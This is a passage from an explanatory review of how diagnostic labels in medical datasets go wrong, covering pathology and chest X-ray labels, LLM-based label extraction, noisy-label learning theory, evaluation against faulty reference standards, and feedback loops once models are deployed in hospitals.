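Developers often reduce such diagnoses to yes or no. If classes III to V count as positive, the published counts imply that 25% of readings of lesions the panel put in those classes would become negative labels, while 8% of readings of milder lesions would become positive. The errors are therefore concentrated in borderline lesions, and in this set of cases they mostly make the disease look milder than the panel judged it.

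Everyday labels are probably better than these figures suggest. Elmore and colleagues chose many difficult cases, whereas about 83% of such biopsies in practice are class I. They estimate that a panel would confirm 82.8% of all diagnoses in ordinary practice. The pathologists in the study also had only one slide per lesion and couldn't ask a colleague or order extra stains. But the panel would move an estimated 16% of the patients whom pathologists diagnose with invasive melanoma to class I or II.

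A larger panel doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to classify 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was "non-invasive melanoma".

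In 72 cases, fewer than five experts agreed on any diagnosis, so the most experienced pathologist decided. This pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other experts, in 28.9% of all slides, while the lowest rate among the experts was 18.8%. The pathologist labeled 37 of the 72 cases as invasive melanoma, and these make up nearly a fifth of all the invasive melanomas in the dataset. Haggenmüller and colleagues released the dataset partly for AI research, and a model trained on it may learn some of that pathologist's habits.

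The panel disagreed with the hospitals' own pathologists on 14.9% of the lesions. The rate was 5.7% at one hospital and 17.5% to 19.3% at the five others with enough cases to compare. The hospital with the lowest rate requires two pathologists to agree on a melanoma diagnosis and routinely uses extra stains. A developer who pools data from several hospitals may therefore get much more reliable labels from some than from others.

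Labels taken from the dermatologists' examinations would have been worse. The dermatologists' first diagnosis was not melanoma for 35 of the 272 lesions that the panel called melanoma, and they suspected melanoma in 168 lesions that the panel did not call melanoma. All these lesions were suspicious enough to biopsy, so the figures don't show how many melanomas dermatologists miss in general.

Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that early cancer has no gold standard for a model to learn. In a passage quoted by Health Imaging, they expect algorithms to be more consistent than people but not necessarily "closer to the truth". Consistency has some value when pathologists repeat their own class II diagnosis only 35% of the time. But a model that always gives the same confident answer could hide disagreement among experts.

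They therefore want AI to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer. In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch add that disagreement is useful to patients, who have reason to be more optimistic about an early cancer if some pathologists doubted the diagnosis. A developer who keeps only the majority diagnosis loses this information.

### From an X-ray report to a label

Radiologists write reports for other doctors, not for developers. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes how software turned these reports into labels for NIH-CXR14, the collection used in much of the chest drain research. The software searched each report for 14 findings, tried to exclude negated mentions, such as "no pneumothorax", and uncertain ones, and labeled the image normal if it found no disease.

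Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked the results in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. He looked at 50 images for each label and judged whether the finding was visible, first by a generous rule and then by one closer to clinical practice. The last column below shows how often the software's positive labels were correct when its original developers tested it on another collection.

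| Label | Correct, generous rule | Correct, clinical rule | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not tested |

The emphysema result was a software error: in 86% of those images, the patient had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, instead of the lung disease. The pneumothorax labels had a different problem, which the figure does not show. Chest drains were present in 80% of the positive cases, and among those without drains, only 60% of the labels were correct.

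Oakden-Rayner attributes much of the mismatch between the labels and the images to the radiologists' reports, which leave out findings that are already known or that don't matter to the doctor who requested the X-ray. These omissions explain missing labels well, but not why so many positive labels had no matching finding visible in the image. He was also the only reader, and he worked from reduced-quality images without the patients' histories.

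Other checks of the same collection gave different results. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, four doctors judged between 65% and 84% of the NIH labels they checked to be correct. But *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* found that the software's labels agreed with three radiologists' consensus on 96.95% of 1,344 images. That study only sorted images into normal and abnormal, which is easier than naming the abnormality. That probably explains only part of the difference, because Oakden-Rayner considered only 76% of the "normal" labels correct even by his generous rule.

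In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) separated the reports' shortcomings from the software's by comparing labels that radiologists had assigned themselves. They used 500 X-ray studies from CheXpert, another public collection. Five radiologists had labeled the images without seeing the reports, and another had labeled the summary section of each report without seeing the images. The five who saw the images found 151 enlarged hearts, but the one who read the reports had labeled 101 of those negative.

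Many of these patients were probably in intensive care, where staff take repeated X-rays and radiologists may mention an enlarged heart only if something important has changed. Some reports mentioned it only in the detailed findings, which the labeler didn't use. Findings missing from the summary were labeled negative, much as untested patients are labeled healthy.

In the other direction, 65 reports were positive for fluid around the lungs and 49 for fluid in the lungs when the image label was negative. The radiologists who wrote the reports often had earlier X-rays, and might write "decreased pulmonary edema" about fluid that was hard to see in the latest image alone. They may well have been right about the patient. This could also explain some of the positive labels that Oakden-Rayner couldn't match to a visible finding. Relabeling the images makes the labels match the pictures better,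 but doesn't always bring them closer to the patient's actual condition.

The list of permitted labels can also cause disagreement. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, distinguish this "schema noise" from mistakes in the labels. In the CheXpert data, for example, radiologists labeling reports had to mark only the most specific finding. If they marked an enlarged heart, they left the broader category "enlarged cardiomediastinum" blank, while radiologists labeling images marked both. This difference probably explains most of the 223 cases labeled positive for the broader category from the image but negative from the report, and it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone misread anything.

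Abdalla and Fine measured how much the label categories used by CheXpert, NIH-CXR14 and a commercial model overlapped. NIH-CXR14, for example, has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, which Oakden-Rayner says radiologists can rarely tell apart without clinical information. Abdalla and Fine also grouped eight people's labels for the 500 CheXpert test cases into many possible panels, to see how much the supposedly gold-standard labels depended on who was on the panel. Eight people can form 56 panels of three, and a developer normally uses only one.

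Some errors are much cruder. In PadChest, Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull with labels for lung disease.

### Language models as label readers

Large language models now do much of this work, and they interpret reports more accurately than keyword software does. Li, Dere and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 246,904 chest X-rays in *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*. A program measured the width of each heart relative to the chest, and the researchers counted a ratio above 0.55 as enlarged. CheXpert's older labeling software gave a positive label to about 24% of the enlarged hearts, compared with about 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

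Both programs read the same reports, so the older software must have missed some enlarged hearts that the reports mentioned. The 57% that Llama left unlabeled are harder to interpret, because the radiologist may not have mentioned the heart, Llama may have misread the report, or the measuring program may have been wrong.

A newer model made fewer mistakes in a more direct comparison. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check 439,812 existing labels from 24,434 reports in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans. Its labels matched 96.4% of them. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the mismatches and judged GPT-5.4 correct in 72. If those 97 were typical, about 2.7% of the existing labels were wrong, and GPT-5.4 was wrong on about 0.9%. These estimates exclude cases where both made the same mistake, and they exclude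 errors in the reports themselves, because the radiologists judged only whether the labels matched the reports.

A small error rate per label can still affect many patients. Each report had 18 labels, so if the 3.6% of labels with disagreements were scattered at random, almost half of the reports would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult reports, which would make the share smaller.

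This is one reason another 2026 result looks so much worse. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, used GPT-4o to extract findings from reports and a smaller model to match them to 12 labels. Three radiologists then compared each of 1,000 X-rays with its whole set of labels. For 619 X-rays, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the set.

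Wei and colleagues counted "agree mostly" as disagreement and chose images with a range of difficulty, so the language models didn't necessarily misread 61.9% of the reports. The reviewing radiologists saw the images but not the reports, so some of the disagreement was with the radiologist who wrote the report. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, most of all about airspace opacity, a broad term for cloudy areas in the lungs. This is a little surprising, since the radiologists in *inter and intra observer agreement* agreed most on broad, descriptive labels.

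Language models can also miss a radiologist's uncertainty when they label reports. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), a model that labeled German reports on arm X-rays identified only some of the uncertain cases that people had found. When a radiologist writes "cannot exclude a fracture", a yes or no label overstates how certain they were.

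When a finding is rare, even an accurate labeling program can produce positive labels that are mostly wrong. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) cites 95% to 98% agreement between GPT-4 and experts on cancer findings in CT reports. If a program correctly labels 95% of reports that mention a finding and 95% of those that don't, and 20 of 1,000 reports mention it, the program will produce 19 correct positive labels and 49 incorrect ones, so 72% of the positive labels will be wrong.

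### Codes chosen for payment

Billing codes can be wrong even when the test, the reading and the report are all correct. They can miss many cases, as they do with heart attacks, and they can include diseases that doctors considered but did not diagnose.

Hospitals may also have a financial reason to choose one defensible code over another. Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 patients with pneumonia, 30 of whom also meet a definition of sepsis. If sepsis pays more, one hospital might code all 30 as sepsis, while the other, with less thorough coders, codes only 10. Sepsis then looks three times as common at the first hospital, although the patients are equally ill. The labels may also change if the payment rules change.

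### What "the underlying disease" means

A label can be wrong about a disease only if there is a fact about whether the patient has it. In some cases there clearly is, as when a clot blocks an artery. The clot is there whether or not anyone looks for it, and a better scan or an autopsy could reveal it. A model has learned to predict the disease rather than the diagnosis to the extent that it is right about patients whose doctors were wrong. A model that had learned to predict stroke in this way would give a high probability of stroke to the dizzy woman whose doctor blamed her inner ear.

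Even then, people may have to decide where the disease begins. Arteries narrow gradually, so someone has to choose how much narrowing counts. Li and colleagues' cut-off classes a heart with a ratio of 0.56 as enlarged, but not one with a ratio of 0.54. Training a model to estimate the ratio, and letting the hospital choose the cut-off, can avoid part of this problem.

Early cancer is harder to label. Adamson and Welch, as quoted by Healthcare IT News, describe cancer as "a tumor destined to cause symptoms". This definition gives each tumour a correct label, but the label depends on what the tumour would do later, and doctors usually remove it before anyone can find out. Some patients are therefore *overdiagnosed*, meaning that they receive a correct diagnosis by current criteria for something that would never have harmed them.

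Diagnostic criteria can also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined 20-year-old cases without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called abnormal moles. A model trained on the earlier diagnoses would have learned a different boundary between abnormal moles and melanomas from one trained on the later diagnoses, even though the tissue was the same.

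For a borderline mole, "learning the disease" could mean predicting whether it would spread if left alone. Pathologists' labels don't show this, and later deaths show it only for cancers that treatment failed to cure. Predicting how experts would vote is more achievable. If five out of eight experts would call a lesion melanoma, 62.5% is a good estimate of expert opinion, but not of the patient's risk of dying from melanoma.

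In psychiatry, the criteria do even more to define the condition. For a major depressive episode, the standard American manual requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, along with other criteria such as distress or difficulty functioning. No blood test or scan can disprove a diagnosis that meets the criteria. If the threshold dropped to four symptoms, more people would have the disorder without any change in how they felt.

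A hurried psychiatrist can still make mistakes, such as recording depression in someone with bipolar disorder because they didn't ask about past mania. In that case, learning the disease could mean predicting what a careful interview would have found instead of the diagnosis on file. Researchers could also train a model to predict who will recover on a particular drug. They could check that outcome without relying on the original diagnosis, but people with the same diagnosis may respond differently, and people with different diagnoses may respond to the same drug.

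## When a model repeats the errors in its labels and when it corrects them

A model trained on clinicians' faulty labels sometimes repeats their mistakes and sometimes makes fewer. The outcome depends mostly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that shows up in the model's inputs.

### The argument for a ceiling

Rastall makes the most pessimistic claim. Hospital databases treat a diagnosis as correct unless somebody revises it, so he predicts a "dataset ceiling effect": AI trained on ordinary records will be only as accurate as the current health system, "and never better". The argument runs roughly as follows:

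1. Labels record what clinicians diagnosed, which is sometimes wrong.
2. Clinicians' errors are related to things the model receives as inputs, such as age or symptoms.
3. Training rewards a model for agreeing with the labels.
4. The model therefore reproduces the clinicians' errors.

Rastall doesn't spell out the link between errors and inputs, but his conclusion needs it.

Most labels record diagnoses. Rastall exempts software that finds cancer on pathology slides or pneumonia on X-rays, but this seems too generous given how often pathologists and radiologists disagree.

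Training rewards a model for agreeing with its labels, and the model does this by learning how often patients with similar inputs get a positive label. Suppose a tired radiologist misses one stroke in five, regardless of the patient or the scan. Nothing in the inputs shows which strokes the radiologist will miss, so the model can't reproduce the individual mistakes in new patients. The best it can do is give every patient with a stroke an 80% probability of a stroke label.

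The argument therefore depends on how the errors relate to the inputs.

### From true risk to the chance of a positive label

Let x be a patient's inputs and p(x) the true probability of disease in patients with those inputs. Labels, like tests, have a sensitivity and a specificity. The sensitivity, se(x), is the share of diseased patients with inputs x who get a positive label, and the specificity, sp(x), is the share of healthy patients with those inputs who get a negative one.

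A positive label can arise in two ways. Either the patient has the disease and the clinician recognises it, which has probability se(x)p(x), or the patient is healthy and the clinician diagnoses it anyway, which has probability (1 − sp(x))(1 − p(x)). Adding the two gives

P(positive label | x) = se(x)p(x) + (1 − sp(x))(1 − p(x)).

With enough data, a flexible model will estimate this quantity instead of p(x). If there are no false positives, the second term disappears and the formula is the same as the one for untested patients. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves an equivalent formula and works out when a model trained on such labels can still be right.

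The simplest case is random label error, where se and sp are the same for everyone. The formula then becomes

P(positive label | x) = (1 − sp) + (se + sp − 1)p(x).

This is a straight line, which slopes upwards if se + sp is greater than 1, meaning that diseased patients are more likely than healthy ones to get a positive label. A patient with a higher true risk then always gets a higher estimate, so patients are still ranked correctly, but the estimates usually differ from the true risks. If se is 0.8 and sp is 0.95, a true risk of 2% becomes 6.5%, 20% stays at 20%, and 60% becomes 50%. A developer who knows se and sp can reverse the calculation.

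A model can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease that leaves a clear sign on a scan. Hurried clinicians miss the disease in 20 of the 100 and wrongly diagnose it in 45 of the other 900, making 65 mistakes at random. A model trained on many such cases will learn that patients with the sign have an 80% chance of a positive label and patients without it have a 5% chance. If the hospital treats anything above 50% as positive, the model will be right about all 1,000 patients.

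The example is easier than most real cases, because real signs are rarely so clear. The result also depends on the cut-off. If the clinicians had recognised only 40 of the 100 cases, the model would give patients with the sign an estimate of 40%, and a hospital using a 50% cut-off would miss all of them, even though the ranking would still be perfect.

Rastall lists consistency as one of AI's advantages, since doctors get tired. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can never be more accurate than the doctors it learns from, because averaging out the mistakes they make when tired is one way it could become more accurate.

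### How much random error can a network tolerate?

Experiments on ordinary pictures suggested that a network can learn well even when a great many of its labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image networks on correctly labeled examples mixed with others whose labels they had picked at random. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still recognised over 90% of digits after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was over 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

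This works because random labels push the model's parameters in different directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while the effects of correct labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues also tried making some wrong labels more common than others, such as the digits a network most often confused with the right one. This made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

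These results are less reassuring for medicine, because a diagnosis is often a choice between two answers, so all the errors fall on the same wrong one. With ten digits to choose from, a random label is right a tenth of the time, and each wrong digit gets only a small share of the errors. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. That limit is 90% for ten categories but 50% for two. The proof also requires the errors to be symmetric, meaning that no wrong answer is more likely than another.

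Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing correct ones. When a hospital records a stroke as an inner ear disorder, its data gains a wrong label and also loses a correct one. In their experiments, losing correct labels did more damage than adding wrong ones. The networks also needed more correct labels as the proportion of wrong ones grew. They reached 90% accuracy on the handwritten digits with 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, but needed 10,000 when there were 50, and few hospitals have that many confirmed cases of a rare disease.

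In these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular picture, so a badly written 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one. Clinicians, however, make more mistakes about some patients than about others, and this is the biggest difference between the experiments and medicine.

### When the order reverses

Consider two dizzy patients, with invented numbers. The first is 35 and has a true stroke risk of 30%, but clinicians recognise only half of the strokes in patients like her. The second is 80 and has a true risk of 20%, and clinicians recognise 90% of the strokes in patients like him. The specificity of the labels is 0.95 for both. Their chances of a stroke label are

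- 35-year-old: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.185
- 80-year-old: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.220

A model that fits the labels perfectly will wrongly rank the older patient as more likely to have had a stroke. Collecting ten times as many records would only make its estimates of 18.5% and 22% more precise.

Unequal recognition doesn't always reverse the ranking. If clinicians recognised 65% of strokes in patients like the 35-year-old, her chance of a stroke label would be 23% and the ranking would be correct. It reverses only if they recognise fewer than about 62%.

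As in the undertesting example, nobody can find the true risks from the labels alone. Im and Grigas (2023) give a general version of this result in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They conclude that when error rates vary from case to case, learning a reliable model from faulty labels requires some correct labels or strong assumptions.

One such assumption is that people make most of their mistakes on hard cases. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking of patients by risk stays the same if the chance of a wrong label depends only on a patient's true risk and is highest when that risk is near 50%. The rate of missed cases also must not grow relative to the rate of false positives as risk rises. They tested this on handwritten 6s and 7s by giving wrong labels most often to the digits that were hardest to tell apart. A simple model sorted 94% of new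 digits correctly when 30% of the training labels were wrong, but only 69% when 45% were wrong.

Pathologists' diagnoses of moles partly fit this assumption, since pathologists agree most about the clearly harmless and the clearly advanced lesions. Missed strokes fit it much less well. The assumption requires two patients with the same true risk to have the same chance of a wrong label, but emergency departments miss a far larger share of strokes in young patients than in old ones.

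Menon and colleagues also show that a model can still learn which of two answers is more probable when the error rate varies freely from patient to patient. This requires that a wrong label is always less than 50% likely, and equally likely for diseased and healthy patients with the same inputs. But the result applies only to a cut-off of 50%, and a hospital might well want to scan anyone with a 10% risk of stroke. Among patients with a true risk of 10%, 14% have a positive label if 5% of labels are wrong for patients like them, and 26% do if 20% are wrong. No single cut-off on the model's output can therefore correspond to a 10% risk in both groups.

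Rastall's claim is therefore much closer to the truth when clinicians routinely mistake strokes for inner ear disorders, the kind of error in his own example, than when a busy reader makes random mistakes.

### Errors confined to one group

As with undertesting, a model can only learn a group's errors separately if its inputs reveal who belongs to the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, show this by splitting the model's target into a weighted average over groups:

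P(Y | x) = Σ P(Y | x, a) P(a | x),

where Y is the label, a is the group, and the sum runs over all groups. If an image makes the group obvious, P(a | x) is close to 1 for one group, and the model can fit that group's labels, mistakes included. If the image says nothing about the group, everyone gets the same average, and the correctly labeled patients dilute the errors.

An experiment first published in 2023 used 11 pairings of an image collection with a patient characteristic such as age, sex or race. For each pairing, the researchers relabeled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They compared networks trained on these labels with networks trained on the original ones, and tested both against the original labels. A network's ability to identify the group varied widely, from an AUROC of 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

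Where that AUROC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the easier the mislabeled group was to identify, the more accuracy tended to fall for that group, while the other group was mostly unharmed. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that outline structures in images.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) also examined the effect of group size in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They used about 192,000 mammograms and trained a network to separate dense breast tissue (categories C and D on the radiologists' scale) from less dense tissue (A and B). The groups were three makes of scanner, which a network could tell apart perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images into three random groups, which it couldn't tell apart at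 all.

In each experiment, they chose one group and changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of its category C patients. They left category D alone because a radiologist would be more likely to confuse B with C than with D. They used a separate validation set to choose the cut-off at which the model classified 10% of the images labeled "not dense" as dense. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same errors as the training data. The table shows the share of dense images that the model recognized in the mislabeled group.

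| Mislabeled group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong training labels, correct validation labels | Wrong labels in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| A random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

The model largely repeated the errors for the two smaller makes of scanner, Fujifilm and GE. The image counts in each category imply that the altered labels still marked roughly 72% of the dense images from these scanners as dense, and the model recognised only slightly more.

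For Hologic, the altered training labels marked about 73% of the dense images correctly, while the model recognised 90% when its cut-off was set using correct labels. The model also wrongly flagged 9.6% of the images that weren't dense, an error absent from the altered labels. Overall, it classified about 90% of the Hologic images correctly, slightly better than its training labels at about 87%.

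With a cut-off based on faulty labels, the model did far worse than the labels it learned from. The counts imply that about 19% of the images labeled "not dense" were now actually dense. A model that recognised them would appear to give too many false alarms, so the researchers had to raise the cut-off until only 1.2% of the Hologic images that weren't dense tested positive. The 51.8% is therefore mostly a result of the high cut-off, and a hospital could correct much of it with a modest set of reliable labels.

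Stanley and colleagues assumed that the original density labels were correct, although density is a radiologist's judgement. They tested only one error rate, in one direction. Makes of scanner are also easier to identify than most groups of patients.

The "group" can also be the people who supplied the labels. In the German study of suspicious moles, some hospitals' diagnoses were much more reliable than others'. If a model can identify a slide's hospital, perhaps from differences in staining, it could learn each hospital's habits separately.

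### Why ordinary testing rewards copying

Developers usually test a model on cases they set aside from the same dataset, so the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the clinicians gave positive labels to 80 of the 100 people with the disease and 45 of the 900 without it. Here is how a perfect model compares with one that copies the labels exactly.

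| | Perfect model | Model that copies the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, judged by the labels | 64% | 100% |
| Specificity, judged by the labels | 98% | 100% |
| Sensitivity, judged by disease state | 100% | 80% |
| Specificity, judged by disease state | 100% | 95% |

The perfect model flags only 80 of the 125 patients with positive labels, because the other 45 are healthy. Its measured sensitivity of 64% looks like a serious failure, so a developer choosing between the two models would pick the wrong one.

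If the errors were random, a model could not reproduce them in new patients. It can do so only when its inputs help predict where clinicians went wrong, as when a note shows that the doctor has already dismissed the possibility of a stroke. An ordinary test uses labels with the same kinds of errors, so it favors models that can use evidence of clinicians' decisions in the record.

Testing a model against clinicians' recorded diagnoses treats those diagnoses as 100% correct, so no model can appear more accurate than the clinicians, even if it is.

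Faulty test labels have made recent language models look worse than they are. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) re-examined MedCalc-Bench, a test of how well models calculate medical scores. Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers. The same responses scored substantially higher against recalculated answers, which matched physicians' own calculations much better than the original answers did.

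Changing the reference standard can also mislead if it changes which cases are included. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that AI assistance seemed to improve people's X-ray readings less when an independent radiologist's standard replaced the original labels. But in one analysis, the original labels gave a similarly weak result on the same 27 images, so most of the apparent change in that analysis came from dropping images rather than correcting labels.

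### Correcting the score

If researchers know how accurate the reference standard is, they can try to calculate a test's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the formulas and gives an example in which a test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% when compared with a reference standard whose own sensitivity is 90% and specificity 85%. After correction, the test's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity 86%.

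Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, apply an equivalent method to a study that compared a test of anal cells with a biopsy for detecting precancerous changes. The biopsy was known to miss about a quarter of cases. Correcting for these misses raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%, which could easily change a doctor's decision about using it.

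Both corrections assume that, among patients with the same disease state, the test and the reference standard err independently. This is a poor assumption for a model trained on the same kind of labels that researchers use to judge it, though it may be reasonable for two tests that work in different ways. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the corrections failed when the test and the reference standard shared errors.

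A model that copies its labels, errors included, has apparent scores of 100%, and the correction then gives it a sensitivity of 158%, which is obviously impossible. A model that copies only some of the errors could get a corrected figure that looks plausible but is still too high.

### Agreement with several readers

Another way to test whether a model is more accurate than its labels is to compare it with several people. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) studied ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. For each of 3,495 heart ultrasound exams, the researchers randomly chose whether AI or a sonographer, the specialist who performs the scans, would make the first measurement. A cardiologist who didn't know which had made it then corrected it if necessary.

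Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The first measurement can influence the cardiologist, but the final results in the AI group were also slightly closer to those another cardiologist had recorded earlier, with an average difference of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in the sonographer group.

The model was trained on 144,184 videos from a different hospital, presumably labeled with clinicians' own measurements. If so, this is evidence that errors in the labels don't strictly limit a model's accuracy, since the model did better than experienced people who do this work every day. But accuracy was judged by agreement with cardiologists, so a model that had learned cardiologists' shared habits would also do well.

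*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for 23 heart measurements in 602 ultrasound studies. A model's measurements differed less from those of any one of three human readers than the readers' measurements differed from one another.

Averaging out random error would make a model agree with each reader more closely than the readers agree with each other. Suppose each reader's result is the true value, plus a bias that all the readers share, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two readers then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points. The difference between a reader and a model that has learned the readers' average has a standard deviation of only 5 points. The shared bias cancels out of both comparisons, so if every reader overestimates by 4 points, the model will too, and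 it will still agree with them just as closely.

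## AI-written notes and AI-made labels in later data

Once a hospital starts using a model, the model's output can affect the records that developers use to train later models. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, calls this a data feedback loop. It can happen in medicine when a risk score influences whom doctors test or treat, when software writes part of a patient's notes, or when one model supplies the labels for another.

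### Risk scores that change who gets tested

Chang and colleagues describe how a model could prolong undertesting. If undertesting has led a model to underestimate a group's risk, doctors who follow the model will keep testing that group too rarely, and the next set of labels will have the same fault.

Whether the problem gets worse depends on how the hospital uses the estimates. In the earlier example, doctors tested 900 of 1,000 patients with typical symptoms and 300 of 1,000 with atypical symptoms, and the model estimated the risks at 9% and 3% instead of 10% for both. If the hospital divides the same 1,200 tests in proportion to these estimates, it will again test 900 and 300 patients, and the error will stay the same. If it tests the highest-risk patients first, it will test all 1,000 typical patients and only 200 atypical ones, and the next model will estimate the risks at 10% and 2%.

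Chang and colleagues found unequal testing in real hospital records, but the rest of the loop is their hypothesis about what would happen if a hospital used such a model.

### When a false alarm becomes a label

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a loop in which false alarms come true. In their example, a model wrongly predicts that a very ill patient will die. The doctors trust it and give palliative care to keep the patient comfortable, instead of a treatment that would have worked. The patient dies, and the false alarm goes into the data as a correct prediction.

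The simulation used 31,269 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model predicted death for a survivor and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the label to death. They then retrained the model and chose a new cut-off that flagged a fixed share of the recorded survivors, usually 20%. They tested each version on separate patients whose labels they had not changed.

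With a simple model and doctors who always trusted it, the share of true survivors flagged kept rising, while the AUROC stayed about the same. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with normal care, and the model flags 180 of them (20%). Those 180 become recorded deaths, leaving 720 recorded survivors. A new cut-off that flags 20% of the 720 adds another 144 patients, so the model now flags 324 of the 900, or 36%. Repeating this with new batches of patients raises the figure to 49% and then 59%. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change.

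The AUROC did fall in another experiment, which used a more flexible type of model and followed the hospital's data year by year. Retraining the model every year gave better results than never updating it when there was no feedback, but worse results when there was.

Retraining on only the latest year of data was among the worst choices when the model's predictions influenced later labels, although earlier research on the same hospital's data had favoured it because it adapts quickly to changes such as a new record system. Keeping all the older data slowed the rise in false alarms, because most of the older labels were still correct. False alarms also rose more slowly when doctors accepted only some of the predictions.

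Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Real doctors are very unlikely to withdraw treatment from a fifth of the patients who could survive, and most false alarms don't cause the outcome they predict. For example, a false alarm for stroke may lead to an unnecessary scan, but it doesn't cause a stroke.

A model can also distort later data by improving treatment. Suppose 100 patients have measurements that imply a 40% risk of death, and a model's warning prompts treatment that saves half of those who would have died. Only 20 die, so a model retrained on their records estimates the risk at 20%. That is correct for patients who get the treatment. But if 20% is too low to trigger a warning, the next patients may not be treated.

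Akhil Vaid and colleagues studied this problem in a 2023 simulation. In University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid says they wanted to understand the wider consequences of sparing a patient kidney damage or death. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results from data on 130,000 critical care admissions. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. When both models came into use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

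The second result means a developer can have this problem without retraining a model, because another company's software may already have changed the hospital's data. The size of the effect is much less certain because it depends on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works, which researchers rarely know in advance.

### AI summaries in a patient's record

AI scribes are programs that draft clinical notes, often from a recording of the consultation. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) say in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* that many health systems already use such tools at scale. They tested how AI-written text in a record affects another language model that reads it.

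In one study, language models wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay for 300 MIMIC-III admissions, one per patient. Their versions were compared with the ones clinicians had written at the time. Seven models read the records, and a separate set-up added text to the records beforehand.

In the first experiment, the researchers inserted AI-written summaries of each patient's earlier notes into copies of the patient's record. In other copies of the same records, they inserted text of the same length in the same places, either copied from earlier notes or taken from standard templates. The inserted text made up 5% to 50% of the final record.

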